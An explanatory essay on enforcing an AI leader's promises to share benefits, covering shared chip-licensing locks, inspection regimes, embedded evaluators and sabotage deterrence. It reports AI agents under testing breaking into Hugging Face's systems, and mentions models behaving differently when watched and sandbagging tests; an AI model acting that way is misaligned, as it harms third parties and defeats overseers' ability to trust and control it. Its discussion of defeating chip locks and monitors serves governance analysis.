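Suppose the United States, China, France, India and Japan each hold a key, and four of them must approve a training run. An American company wants to train a model on 100,000 chips for 120 days. It sends the holders a list of the chips and the amount of computation it needs. They check that the United States is up to date with its payments, and four of them sign a license for the first 30 days. The company asks for a new license before each one expires.

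On day 50 the United States misses a payment. China and India refuse to sign the next license, so the chips stop on day 60. If the United States pays, the company can resume training from its last saved copy of the model.

The holders punish a default by not renewing the chips' licenses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that letting a license expire is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because its owner could block any shutdown command. Shorter licenses would bring the penalty sooner but give the holders more chances to miss a renewal by accident.

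### How many signatures to require

If *k* of *n* holders must approve, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block. If four of five must approve, for example, any two can block. The table assumes that each holder is independently unavailable 5 percent of the time. The last column assumes that the United States has defaulted and signs its own request, and that each of the other four has an even chance of giving in to American pressure.

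| Approvals needed | Holders needed to block | Approval possible at one renewal | All 12 monthly renewals possible | United States gets approval after default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 69% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 97.7% | 76% | 31% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 77.4% | 5% | 6% |

Requiring all five signatures gives the partners the most protection, but the chips would almost certainly stop by accident at least once a year. A company could reduce that risk by requesting each renewal a few weeks early. The last column is less reliable because the holders would watch each other, and if one surrendered, others might follow.

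If four of the five countries must sign, China can't block anything without an ally. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect each major state to insist on its own veto, since a coalition could otherwise write rules that hurt only that state. Dividing the keys unequally could provide one. If the United States and China held two keys each, the other three countries held one each, and six of the seven keys had to sign, China could block alone, and so could any two of the smaller holders together.

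### Locks on chips, training runs and weights

The holders' leverage depends on what they can lock.

| Lock on | What stops without approval | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Everything on those chips, including ordinary services | Work on unlocked chips |
| Large training runs | New runs above a set size | Small runs and all finished models |
| Stored model weights | Loading the model onto more machines | Copies already in use or outside the system |

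A lock on chips gives the key holders the most leverage, but American hospitals might lose their AI systems because the US government missed a payment to Kenya. A lock on large training runs does less damage to bystanders, but the chip must be able to detect a training run, even one the company has split into smaller jobs. To lock a model's weights, the developer encrypts them so that only approved chips can decrypt them.

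### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed proposal for such locks is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues developed for ARIA, a British government research agency. It adds a small guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The processor inspects all data entering and leaving the chip and can stop the chip. The enclosure surrounds both of them. If someone breaks in, it erases the secret keys inside and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

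The holders could change the rules by sending signed updates. Each update would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep the old rules by refusing an update. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every approving state has to sign new rules, but a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

A chip owner could also bind itself for a fixed period without joining any larger scheme. The United States could lock in a rule for six months and renew it every three. If it failed to renew, the others would have three months' warning.

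Aarne and Petrie want to use these devices to preserve a balance of power. In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing. They expect states to use this veto rarely, mostly as leverage to make a leading state slow down or share its technology. They also suggest that the leader could send its models to chips in other countries. The recipients could use the models privately but could not copy them or remove their safeguards, and the leader could not take them back.

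This last idea may do more for benefit sharing than the veto, because the partner would keep its access. But the partner would need chips that did not require American licenses, and it would get newer models only if the United States kept sending them.

### What exists in 2026

The hardware locks are much less mature than the cryptography. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research and development. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, and mentioned an early flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. They estimated that, once a manufacturer starts work, chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development.

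A software route could be faster. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips with certain common security features could support licensing within a year through an update to their firmware, the basic software that controls a device. But Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker might defeat this licensing by disturbing the chip's voltage just as it checks a signature.

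Commercial chips are acquiring some of the parts that a shared lock needs. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among all 72 of its AI chips. This protects a customer's data from outsiders, whereas a shared lock has to work against the customer. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), new security hardware takes years to develop. Weak protection against physical attacks would endanger the partners, because the United States would have the chips in its own buildings and could assign as many engineers to them as it wanted. The same weakness endangers the leader when its chips are abroad.

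### Nuclear locks and dual-key missiles

Governments have relied on similar arrangements for nuclear weapons. From 1959 to 1963, Britain's air force operated 60 American Thor missiles. A British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key before a launch, so either country could prevent one. But Britain had no key to the missiles and bombers the United States kept elsewhere. Similarly, a shared lock on some American chips would give the other keyholder no control over the rest.

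In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Nobody could arm a weapon without a code, even if allied troops or terrorists seized it. The United States designed the locks, owned the weapons and kept the codes, whereas the lock in a benefit-sharing deal would have to restrain the country that owned the chips and had probably designed them.

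After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow controlled the codes. Ukraine gave the warheads up, and experts still disagree about how quickly it could have gained control of them. A lock on American chips might likewise only delay the United States. The delay would be useful if the partners could use it to respond, for example by stopping chip supplies.

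### Ways around the lock

The United States would start with many chips that have no locks. Suppose it has 100 units of unlocked capacity, all new chips have locks, and total capacity doubles every year. After three years it has 800 units, of which at most 100 are unlocked. If the partners let its licenses expire, a training run that would have taken three months on all 800 units would take at least two years on the unlocked ones.

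That is a much larger penalty than losing a few data centers abroad. By the formula used for those sites, a country that loses seven eighths of its capacity needs three years to recover if its remaining capacity doubles annually. It needs less than a year if its suppliers deliver as many chips as they had planned, without locks. The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on what the suppliers do.

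Aarne and Petrie note that no state can currently make frontier chips without foreign suppliers. A state that learned to do so could leave the agreement by building unlocked chips, though this would take time and others might notice. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex. They expect such a factory to become feasible if dangerous AI comes to need fewer or simpler chips. The partners would also need a way to find undeclared chips.

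More efficient algorithms make the unlocked chips more useful. If the computing needed for a given result halves every year, the 100 old units can do after three years what would have taken 800 at the start. Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the most capable systems would still depend on locked ones. That dependence matters in a race, where the goal is to stay ahead of a rival, but it helps less with a promise to share, because a leader whose existing AI already makes it rich can stop paying even if it never trains a better model.

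The United States could also tamper with the locks. Petrie and Aarne found that only four security devices on sale had the top American government rating for physical protection, and researchers had broken an older IBM device of this kind. Opening hundreds of thousands of enclosures one by one would be slow and hard to hide. A flaw in the shared software would be worse, since it might unlock every American chip at once while China's stayed locked.

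To guard against hidden flaws, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor for every chip, and the chip would run only if both processors agreed. Then neither side could escape the restrictions by using a secret weakness in its own processor. But either could sabotage the other's chips by making its processor disagree.

They also model when a state would break such an agreement. Suppose that keeping it is worth 1 to each side, winning an unrestricted race is worth 1.5, losing is worth nothing, and the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The first side to defect gains only if

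*1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning > 1,*

which means that its chance must be above 74 percent. If both sides could resume racing immediately, the chance might stay near 50 percent. A side that had secretly learned to open its own locks could have a much better chance, so Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only checks compliance would probably be more stable than one that enforces it with locks. If the United States were certain to win, it would defect in this model unless it thought the chance of catastrophe was at least one in three.

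### Once the training is finished

A veto over training has little force once the United States has the system it wants, because it could still earn enormous sums from that system if the next one were blocked. A lock on chips would still matter, because a finished model needs chips to run. But the United States could move the model to unlocked chips, and Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract it. Running a few copies also takes far less computing power than training the model. Even if every copy stopped, the United States would keep the factories, medicines and weapons that the model had helped it develop.

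The holders would therefore have the most leverage just before a training run that might make the United States dominant. They could refuse to approve it until the United States had made the next large payment or added to its deposit. This would solve part of the timing problem with escrow, since the run could not start on locked chips until the deposit was in place. This approach would work only if the holders recognized which run was likely to be decisive.

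The United States might threaten the key holders instead of attacking the locks. Renewing a license would take approval from four of the five holders, so two would have to refuse to block it. Those two could also destroy their shares of the key if American troops approached, which would leave the United States unable to renew any license. That could make a threat pointless, but losing the same two shares by accident would be disastrous unless the holders had kept backups, which the United States might then try to seize.

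### Deadlock, extortion and misuse

If the holders disagree for long enough, every license expires. Letting a majority extend existing licenses would prevent this, but if any three of the five holders can grant an extension, punishing a default would take three holders instead of two. A few approving states might also secretly sign an extension so that some of their data centers could keep following old rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each state's key in a device that won't sign conflicting updates.

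Two holders could also demand more than the United States owes them. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome this power as a way to force a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. But the United States would probably not agree to a lock that let others demand more every month. The agreement could require the holders to sign unless independent arbitrators had found a breach, and each holder could put up a deposit that it would lose if it refused without cause.

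Another remedy is to let chips keep running for limited uses after their licenses expire. Small groups of chips could still run any program, and large data centers could still run models that the key holders had already approved. A dispute between governments then wouldn't cut off hospitals. But the United States could also keep earning money from those models, so the key holders would lose most of their leverage over a finished system. The key holders could limit the exception to hospitals and other essential services, but a chip can't easily detect who is using its results.

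A coalition of governments might also use the locks to censor AI models or cripple the industry of a country they disliked. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, and Aarne and Petrie would keep enforcement off people's personal devices. They also describe a license system in which any one of several major states can keep a chip running, so all of them must agree before it shuts down. This would protect a partner's chips well, but it could not enforce an American promise if the United States were one of those states, because it could renew its own licenses indefinitely. The agreement could let the partners' chips run with any one key holder's signature and require four signatures for American chips.

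## Inspection rights for rivals

Countries that can switch off the leader's chips or claim its deposit still have to find out whether it has broken its promise. With the United States again as the leader and China as the rival, an inspection agreement would let Chinese inspectors, or people China trusts, examine American data centers, records and AI systems. This would protect China only if the inspectors understood what they saw and found any breach in time for China to respond.

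### Deliveries, declared systems and secret programs

China would have to check that the promised benefits arrive, that the United States has accurately described the AI systems it declared, and that it has no secret ones.

A rival can count money and visit a power plant, but access to AI is harder to check, because the United States could promise its best model and quietly serve a cheaper one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two such promises. If the United States promises access to a particular model, inspectors have to confirm that the answers come from that model. If it promises access to its best model, they also have to confirm that it has nothing better, which requires knowing about every model it has. A promised share of AI revenue is similarly hard to check, since a secret system could earn money that never appears in the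 accounts.

Inspectors of a declared system have to confirm that the declaration is true and that the system follows the rules. A company might lie about its training data, or report it honestly and hope nobody notices that some of it was forbidden.

A secret program is the hardest thing to rule out, because inspectors have to account for every place it could be. The United States could run undeclared work in a data center that inspectors already visit, or build another they don't know about. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and spies to reveal roughly how much a country is investing in chips and electricity, but not what the chips are computing. A data center that trains a new model may look much like one that runs hospital software.

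A leader that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 percent of the time, undeclared work in a known data center 80 percent of the time, and a hidden data center 30 percent of the time. If the United States were the leader and wanted to cheat, it would build the hidden data center, and inspectors would have a 30 percent chance of catching it.

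Baker and colleagues consider only computing work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. That covers training frontier models and running them for large numbers of people. It may not cover a few officials using a finished model in secret, though such use could matter a great deal to a rival.

### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle check both declared and undeclared computing by itself, so an agreement that used several would have some protection if one failed.

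| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips that run only approved software and log their own activity | Inspectors may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices that copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters, plus a trusted cluster that repeats some of the work | A company might fake the work |
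| Whistleblower programs | Employees who report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Outsiders may be unable to confirm the evidence |

In an inspection with sensors, an American company might first declare that it trained a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. It provides an encrypted record of its code, its data and several intermediate versions of the model. Power meters indicate whether the chips did roughly that much work. Inspectors then pick random stretches of the training and repeat them on a small cluster that both countries have secured. If the results match the record, the cluster runs the inspectors' tests on the finished model and reports only whether it passed. This result contains too little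 information to reveal the model, and the company can't prepare for the tests because it never sees the questions.

Combining the layers could make detection much more likely. If each of the six layers had a 30 percent chance of detecting a hidden data center, and they failed independently, together they would detect it 88 percent of the time. But a small project at a remote site might escape several layers for the same reason, so the true figure would be lower.

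AI could also make human sources less useful. If 500 people know about a secret program and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 92 percent. If AI does most of the program's work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

### Readiness

Governments could start interviews and whistleblower programs with little preparation because neither needs new technology. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic, but existing confidential computing systems are probably hackable.

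Harack and colleagues compare what governments could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small data centers and that intelligence agencies use AI for work they want to keep secret.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
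| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

Under a benefit-sharing deal, China could therefore check many deliveries now but would have to wait for reliable checks on what American data centers are doing. If governments began serious work in 2027 and needed the full five years, they would finish in 2032, and the United States might be dominant before then. The work includes building special monitoring hardware, installing it in data centers, and setting up a data center that both sides trust to run the tests.

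Nuclear inspection offers some experience to build on. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the agency's tools one by one for use with AI. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping the United States and the Soviet Union conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

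### Openness and secrecy

The information that would best prove American compliance is also what China would most like to copy. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between transparency and security as the central political obstacle to some agreements. Their institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. It says inspection might be reasonable for traffic statistics, but not for state secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola.

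Some disclosures are safer than others. A list of data centers would help China choose military targets but would not help it much in building a better model. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Model weights and training methods are much more sensitive, because a rival could use them immediately. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing such secrets. The pass-or-fail tests described above are meant to do this, but the United States would need to trust them before allowing their use on its best models.

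Even a perfectly confidential inspection would give China some information. If China learned that an American model was far more capable than it had expected, it might resume racing even though the United States had kept every promise. The agreement could limit the tests to checking compliance, but China would probably want to know how far behind it was before agreeing to slow down.

### When the verifier falls behind

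Chinese inspectors would probably use AI to search records, code and chip designs for signs of cheating, while the United States could use better AI to hide them. The size of that disadvantage depends on how many months the inspectors' AI lags behind and how quickly AI improves:

*inspectors' share of the leader's capability = ½ to the power of (lag ÷ doubling time).*

| Inspectors' lag | Capability doubles every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
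|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 63% | 50% | 25% |
| 8 months | 40% | 25% | 6% |
| 12 months | 25% | 13% | 2% |

If capability doubles every four months, inspectors who are eight months behind work with a quarter of the leader's capability. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lag leaves them with a sixteenth. So the capability gap can widen even if the lag stays the same. To stay at a quarter, they would have to cut their lag to four months.

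This is only an illustration. The four-month figure reflects measurements of how long a task AI can complete, in hours of skilled human work, which is just one kind of capability. AI that can complete tasks a quarter as long is not necessarily a quarter as good at spotting a forged record. Checking is often easier than forging, because the forger has to get every detail right. But an inspector may fail to recognize a trick that the leader's AI invented recently.

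An investigation at OpenAI gives some evidence of how evaluators cope when there is too much for people to read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The volume of material caused much of the trouble, so this was not a clean test of weaker AI judging stronger AI. A rival's inspectors might have even more to read, and some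 of it could be designed to mislead them.

Models may also behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI in which this happened. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, as an open problem in evaluation. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer could cheat more simply, by recognizing inspectors' questions from their wording or network address and faking the results.

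Tests also can't measure ability beyond their hardest tasks. By 2026 the best models had reached the limits of the test sets researchers used to measure the length of tasks that models can complete. An inspector whose hardest task takes an expert two days can't distinguish a model that could do a week's work from one that could do a year's. That makes it harder to tell when a leader is approaching dominance, which is when partners most need to know.

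More access would not remove all of this uncertainty. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain how to interpret it. An honest leader may therefore be unable to say exactly how fast it is advancing.

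### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR carried out that study under a new arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by pledging to do the same, with access similar to an employee's. Both companies also promised independent assessments under a voluntary White House accord.

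Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge, but it can't veto METR's findings.

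Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited publication rights. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

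On 16 November, OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the program falls far short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with anyone else.

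OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen. It has also given Apollo the right to explain publicly what Apollo could not examine. But neither company's evaluators could do the job of a rival's inspectors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Inspectors for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | Anthropic | OpenAI | China, or both governments |
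| What do they investigate? | The company's risks and safety practices | Whether models could subvert safeguards | Whether the United States is keeping its promise |
| Where can they look? | Most internal systems | Selected models, records and staff | Any site where a secret program might be |
| Who learns the details? | METR, while the public sees a redacted report | Apollo, while the public sees a redacted report | People China trusts |

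An evaluator inside Anthropic can't tell China what the US government is doing, or whether another company has a secret data center. The companies participate voluntarily, and China has no right to demand that they continue. In METR's study of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, but China would have to trust an American organization about those conclusions.

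A treaty could still borrow some of these methods. Inspectors would benefit from the right to say publicly what they couldn't examine, as Apollo has. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is another useful precedent. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was releasing anything. Repeated inspections would make it harder for a leader to keep a model out of sight by not releasing it, unless the leader also hid the model from the inspectors.

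### Warning time

Discovering a breach is useful only if the others have time to respond. Suppose a secret training run takes six months and would make the United States dominant. Inspectors find signs of it after two months and need another month to confirm them. That leaves three months of warning. With invented but plausible response times, the options look like this:

| Response | Time needed | Soon enough? |
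|---|---|---|
| A custodian pays out a deposit | 2 weeks | Yes |
| Licenses expire on the declared chips | 1 month | Yes, but a secret site may use chips without locks |
| China resumes training and catches up | 18 months | No |
| Partners sue and seize American property | Several years | No |

Responses that the parties have prepared in advance are therefore worth much more than those they would have to organize after the discovery.

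The same warning is less useful when progress is faster. Over three months, the leader's capability grows by about 70 percent if it doubles every four months, but nearly triples if it doubles every two months. An agreement that allowed 90 days for consultations in 2026 might need to shorten that to 45 if progress became twice as fast.

False alarms make it risky to skip the confirmation. A monitoring system might detect a real secret program 80 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when none exists. If the chance that a program exists is 5 percent before the alarm, it is still only about 30 percent afterward. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 77 percent. China would have good reason to wait for the second alarm, but waiting would leave it less time to respond.

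Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification and escalating to a focused investigation, more intrusive inspections or a temporary shutdown of the suspected computers. A cheating leader could delay at every step, so the agreement should set short deadlines and count a refusal to cooperate as a breach, whatever the inspectors find. Governments could also order a temporary shutdown on weaker evidence than they would require for taking a deposit, since they can reverse a shutdown if the alarm was false.

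### Inspection without equal AI

Inspectors could rely on an older model that both countries have studied for years and that neither can change. China would have less reason to fear that the United States had hidden a flaw in it. But a frozen model falls behind quickly. If capability doubles every four months, it has an eighth of the leading model's capability after one year and a sixty-fourth after two. It would be most useful for routine work, such as comparing power records with declarations, where a stronger opponent has fewer ways to deceive it.

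The United States could also freeze its own systems for a while, moving to a newer model version only after inspectors had approved it. This would keep the gap between inspectors and declared systems from growing, but the United States would lose part of its lead, and the freeze would not address a secret program.

The United States could also lend inspectors its newest AI. That would remove the lag, but China would then be using American software to look for American cheating. China could test the AI by planting fake violations in the records, but the test would not be conclusive, because a model that detected it might report the planted violations and omit the real ones.

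Simpler tools are easier for both sides to trust. Baker and colleagues call for published designs for the security parts of chips, and for methods to check that a finished chip matches its design. They also want small clusters that both sides can physically secure. The two countries could build such a cluster together and keep it sealed, so neither could change it alone. It would rerun only samples of the work, so it could be less powerful than the computers it checked.

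Physical measurements require even less understanding of the AI. If a site declares 100,000 chips that each use 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, it should draw 150 megawatts. If it draws 200, the extra power could run about 33,000 undeclared chips, and inspectors can demand an explanation without knowing what the chips are computing.

Inspectors could also limit how fast data leaves a site. If a site's outside connections could send only one megabit per second in total, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about three months. A site that only trains models might be able to work within that limit, but one that serves millions of customers would need much faster connections. Guards would also have to search people for storage devices, because a drive that holds the whole model can fit in a pocket.

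Inspectors can't use power meters and slow cables to determine whether a model is safe, or whether a partner is getting the service it paid for. These devices also become less informative as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues doubt that limits on computing power can prevent violations indefinitely, and expect that the world will eventually need defenses against dangerous AI.

Inspectors would also do better to start counting chips early. If they began in 2027, they could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center, but they would have to use sales and shipping records to work out where older chips went. The longer they waited, the more chips they would have to trace through records, and the more time the United States would have to hide some of them.

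## Keeping the leader vulnerable

Once inspectors have found a breach, someone must still be able to punish the leader. A leader that nobody can punish has trouble getting anyone to rely on its promises, so it may gain by deliberately staying vulnerable, even though governments normally try to avoid this. The United States, again the leader here, could go without certain defenses, keep depending on foreign suppliers, or set up a penalty that takes effect automatically.

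### Why anyone would want to be sued

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, points out that corporations have a "right" to be sued as well as a right to sue. He sees the right to be sued as the power to make a promise. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because a bank couldn't take it to court if it failed to repay.

He also imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would promise not to, but can't make the promise believable. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to let the kidnapper see him do something he could be blackmailed for. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) surveys models of less dramatic cases, in which people who want to be trusted voluntarily put something at risk.

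Schelling saw nuclear deterrence as an exchange of hostages. Each superpower could destroy the other's population, so neither dared to attack. He cared more about protecting missiles than cities, because a country whose missiles can survive a surprise attack can still punish the attacker. He even suggested that Americans should hope not to find a way to detect Soviet submarines, as long as American submarines were equally safe.

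The means of punishment also have to survive an attempt to disable them. Suppose a country must have 100 missiles left after a surprise attack to deter the attacker, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. By Schelling's arithmetic, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles to get the country below 100 if it starts with 200, but more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. An AI leader's partners would need a similar margin, because a leader that plans to default will first try to disable whatever they could use against it.

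### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay exposed to each other's nuclear missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty, each country could defend only two small areas at least 1,300 kilometers apart, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have at most 100 interceptors. A later protocol cut the two areas to one. Both countries had more than a thousand long-range missiles, so these defenses could not have stopped a retaliatory attack.

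The treaty also banned preparations for a wider defense. Neither side could test air-defense missiles against ballistic missiles, and any new early-warning radars had to be at the edges of a country's territory, facing outward. Large radars take years to build and are easy to see from space, and both sides had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty, and later dismantled the radar.

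The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. In remarks reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, he argued that the greatest threats now came from terrorists and rogue states, and that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against them. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Within days, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, work began in Alaska on a missile defense site that the treaty had prohibited.

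The United States broke no promise by leaving the treaty, and Russia could do little except object. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which could penetrate missile defenses. The Arms Control Association reported that his foreign minister called the withdrawal "a fait accompli" when it took effect. Bush (2002), in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, said the United States would build defenses against limited attacks. Russia's arsenal was large enough to get through such defenses.

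More than twenty years later, the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, while Russia had well over a thousand deployed strategic warheads. So the United States stayed vulnerable after 2002 because missile defense is difficult and expensive, not because it had once agreed to stay vulnerable. An AI leader's partners could not count on that difficulty, because AI might remove it.

Six months' notice would also be too short. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every four months, it almost triples in six. The notice period should last at least as long as the others need to rebuild their leverage, which in the earlier example was the 18 months China needed to resume training and catch up. A leader might still ignore a notice period of that length if nobody could punish it for leaving early.

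### Sabotage as a backstop

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals in AI are already vulnerable to each other. If one country seemed close to building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), the others would sabotage its project. They might start with covert sabotage, then use cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

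Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage would work because the largest data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily, and most AI companies have weak security. They want countries to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a serious escalation.

MAIM is meant to prevent destabilizing superintelligence projects, but a benefit-sharing bargain could use the same vulnerability to enforce payment. The United States would leave its data centers open to Chinese sabotage, and China would not sabotage them as long as it was paid.

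This use avoids one common objection to MAIM. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues argue that the threat may not deter a determined country, because it would lose about as much by giving up its AI project as by having the project sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the country to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions. In a benefit-sharing bargain, the leader keeps its project. If the project is worth 1,000 to the United States and the promised payment is 100, paying is worthwhile when refusing would carry more than a 10 percent chance of sabotage.

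But China might seem unlikely to bomb a data center over a missed payment. Schelling suggests solving such problems by dividing a large threat into small ones. For example, a donor may not dare to end all aid to a country that misuses some of it, but can cut the aid slightly after each offense. Similarly, China could disrupt one data center for a day after each missed payment. The United States might still treat that as an act of war.

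Timing is another problem. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that once AI can do AI research without people, it might advance so far within days or weeks that rivals would have no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that better verification would let countries act earlier. The inspectors in the last section needed three months to find and confirm a secret training run, so sabotage could still stop a six-month project but not a six-week one. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that stopping dangerous AI by force rests on a basic assumption that others can detect some level of progress and interrupt it before it is too late.

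A country with poor intelligence might also attack a project that posed no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable defense of MAIM as an alternative to an unmanaged race, but a weaker reason to enforce payments by sabotage, since a custodian can withhold a deposit without risking a war.

The vulnerability may not last, either. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects become hard to sabotage in other ways, missile strikes will be the only option left, which would be dangerously unstable. The United States also can't easily leave its projects unprotected, because it has to defend its models against criminals and terrorists, and the same defenses would hamper Chinese hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until countries can establish a more verifiable arrangement.

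### Depending on foreign chipmakers

The leader could also stay vulnerable by continuing to buy things it might learn to make itself. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

| What the United States needs | Who controls most of it | Rough time to replace at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, using German optics | A decade or more |
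| Factories for advanced chips | TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung and Intel behind it | 3 to 5 years per factory, if the machines are available |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States | 2 to 4 years |
| Light-sensitive chemicals and silicon wafers | Mainly Japanese companies | Several years |
| Refined gallium and rare earths | Mainly China | Several years |

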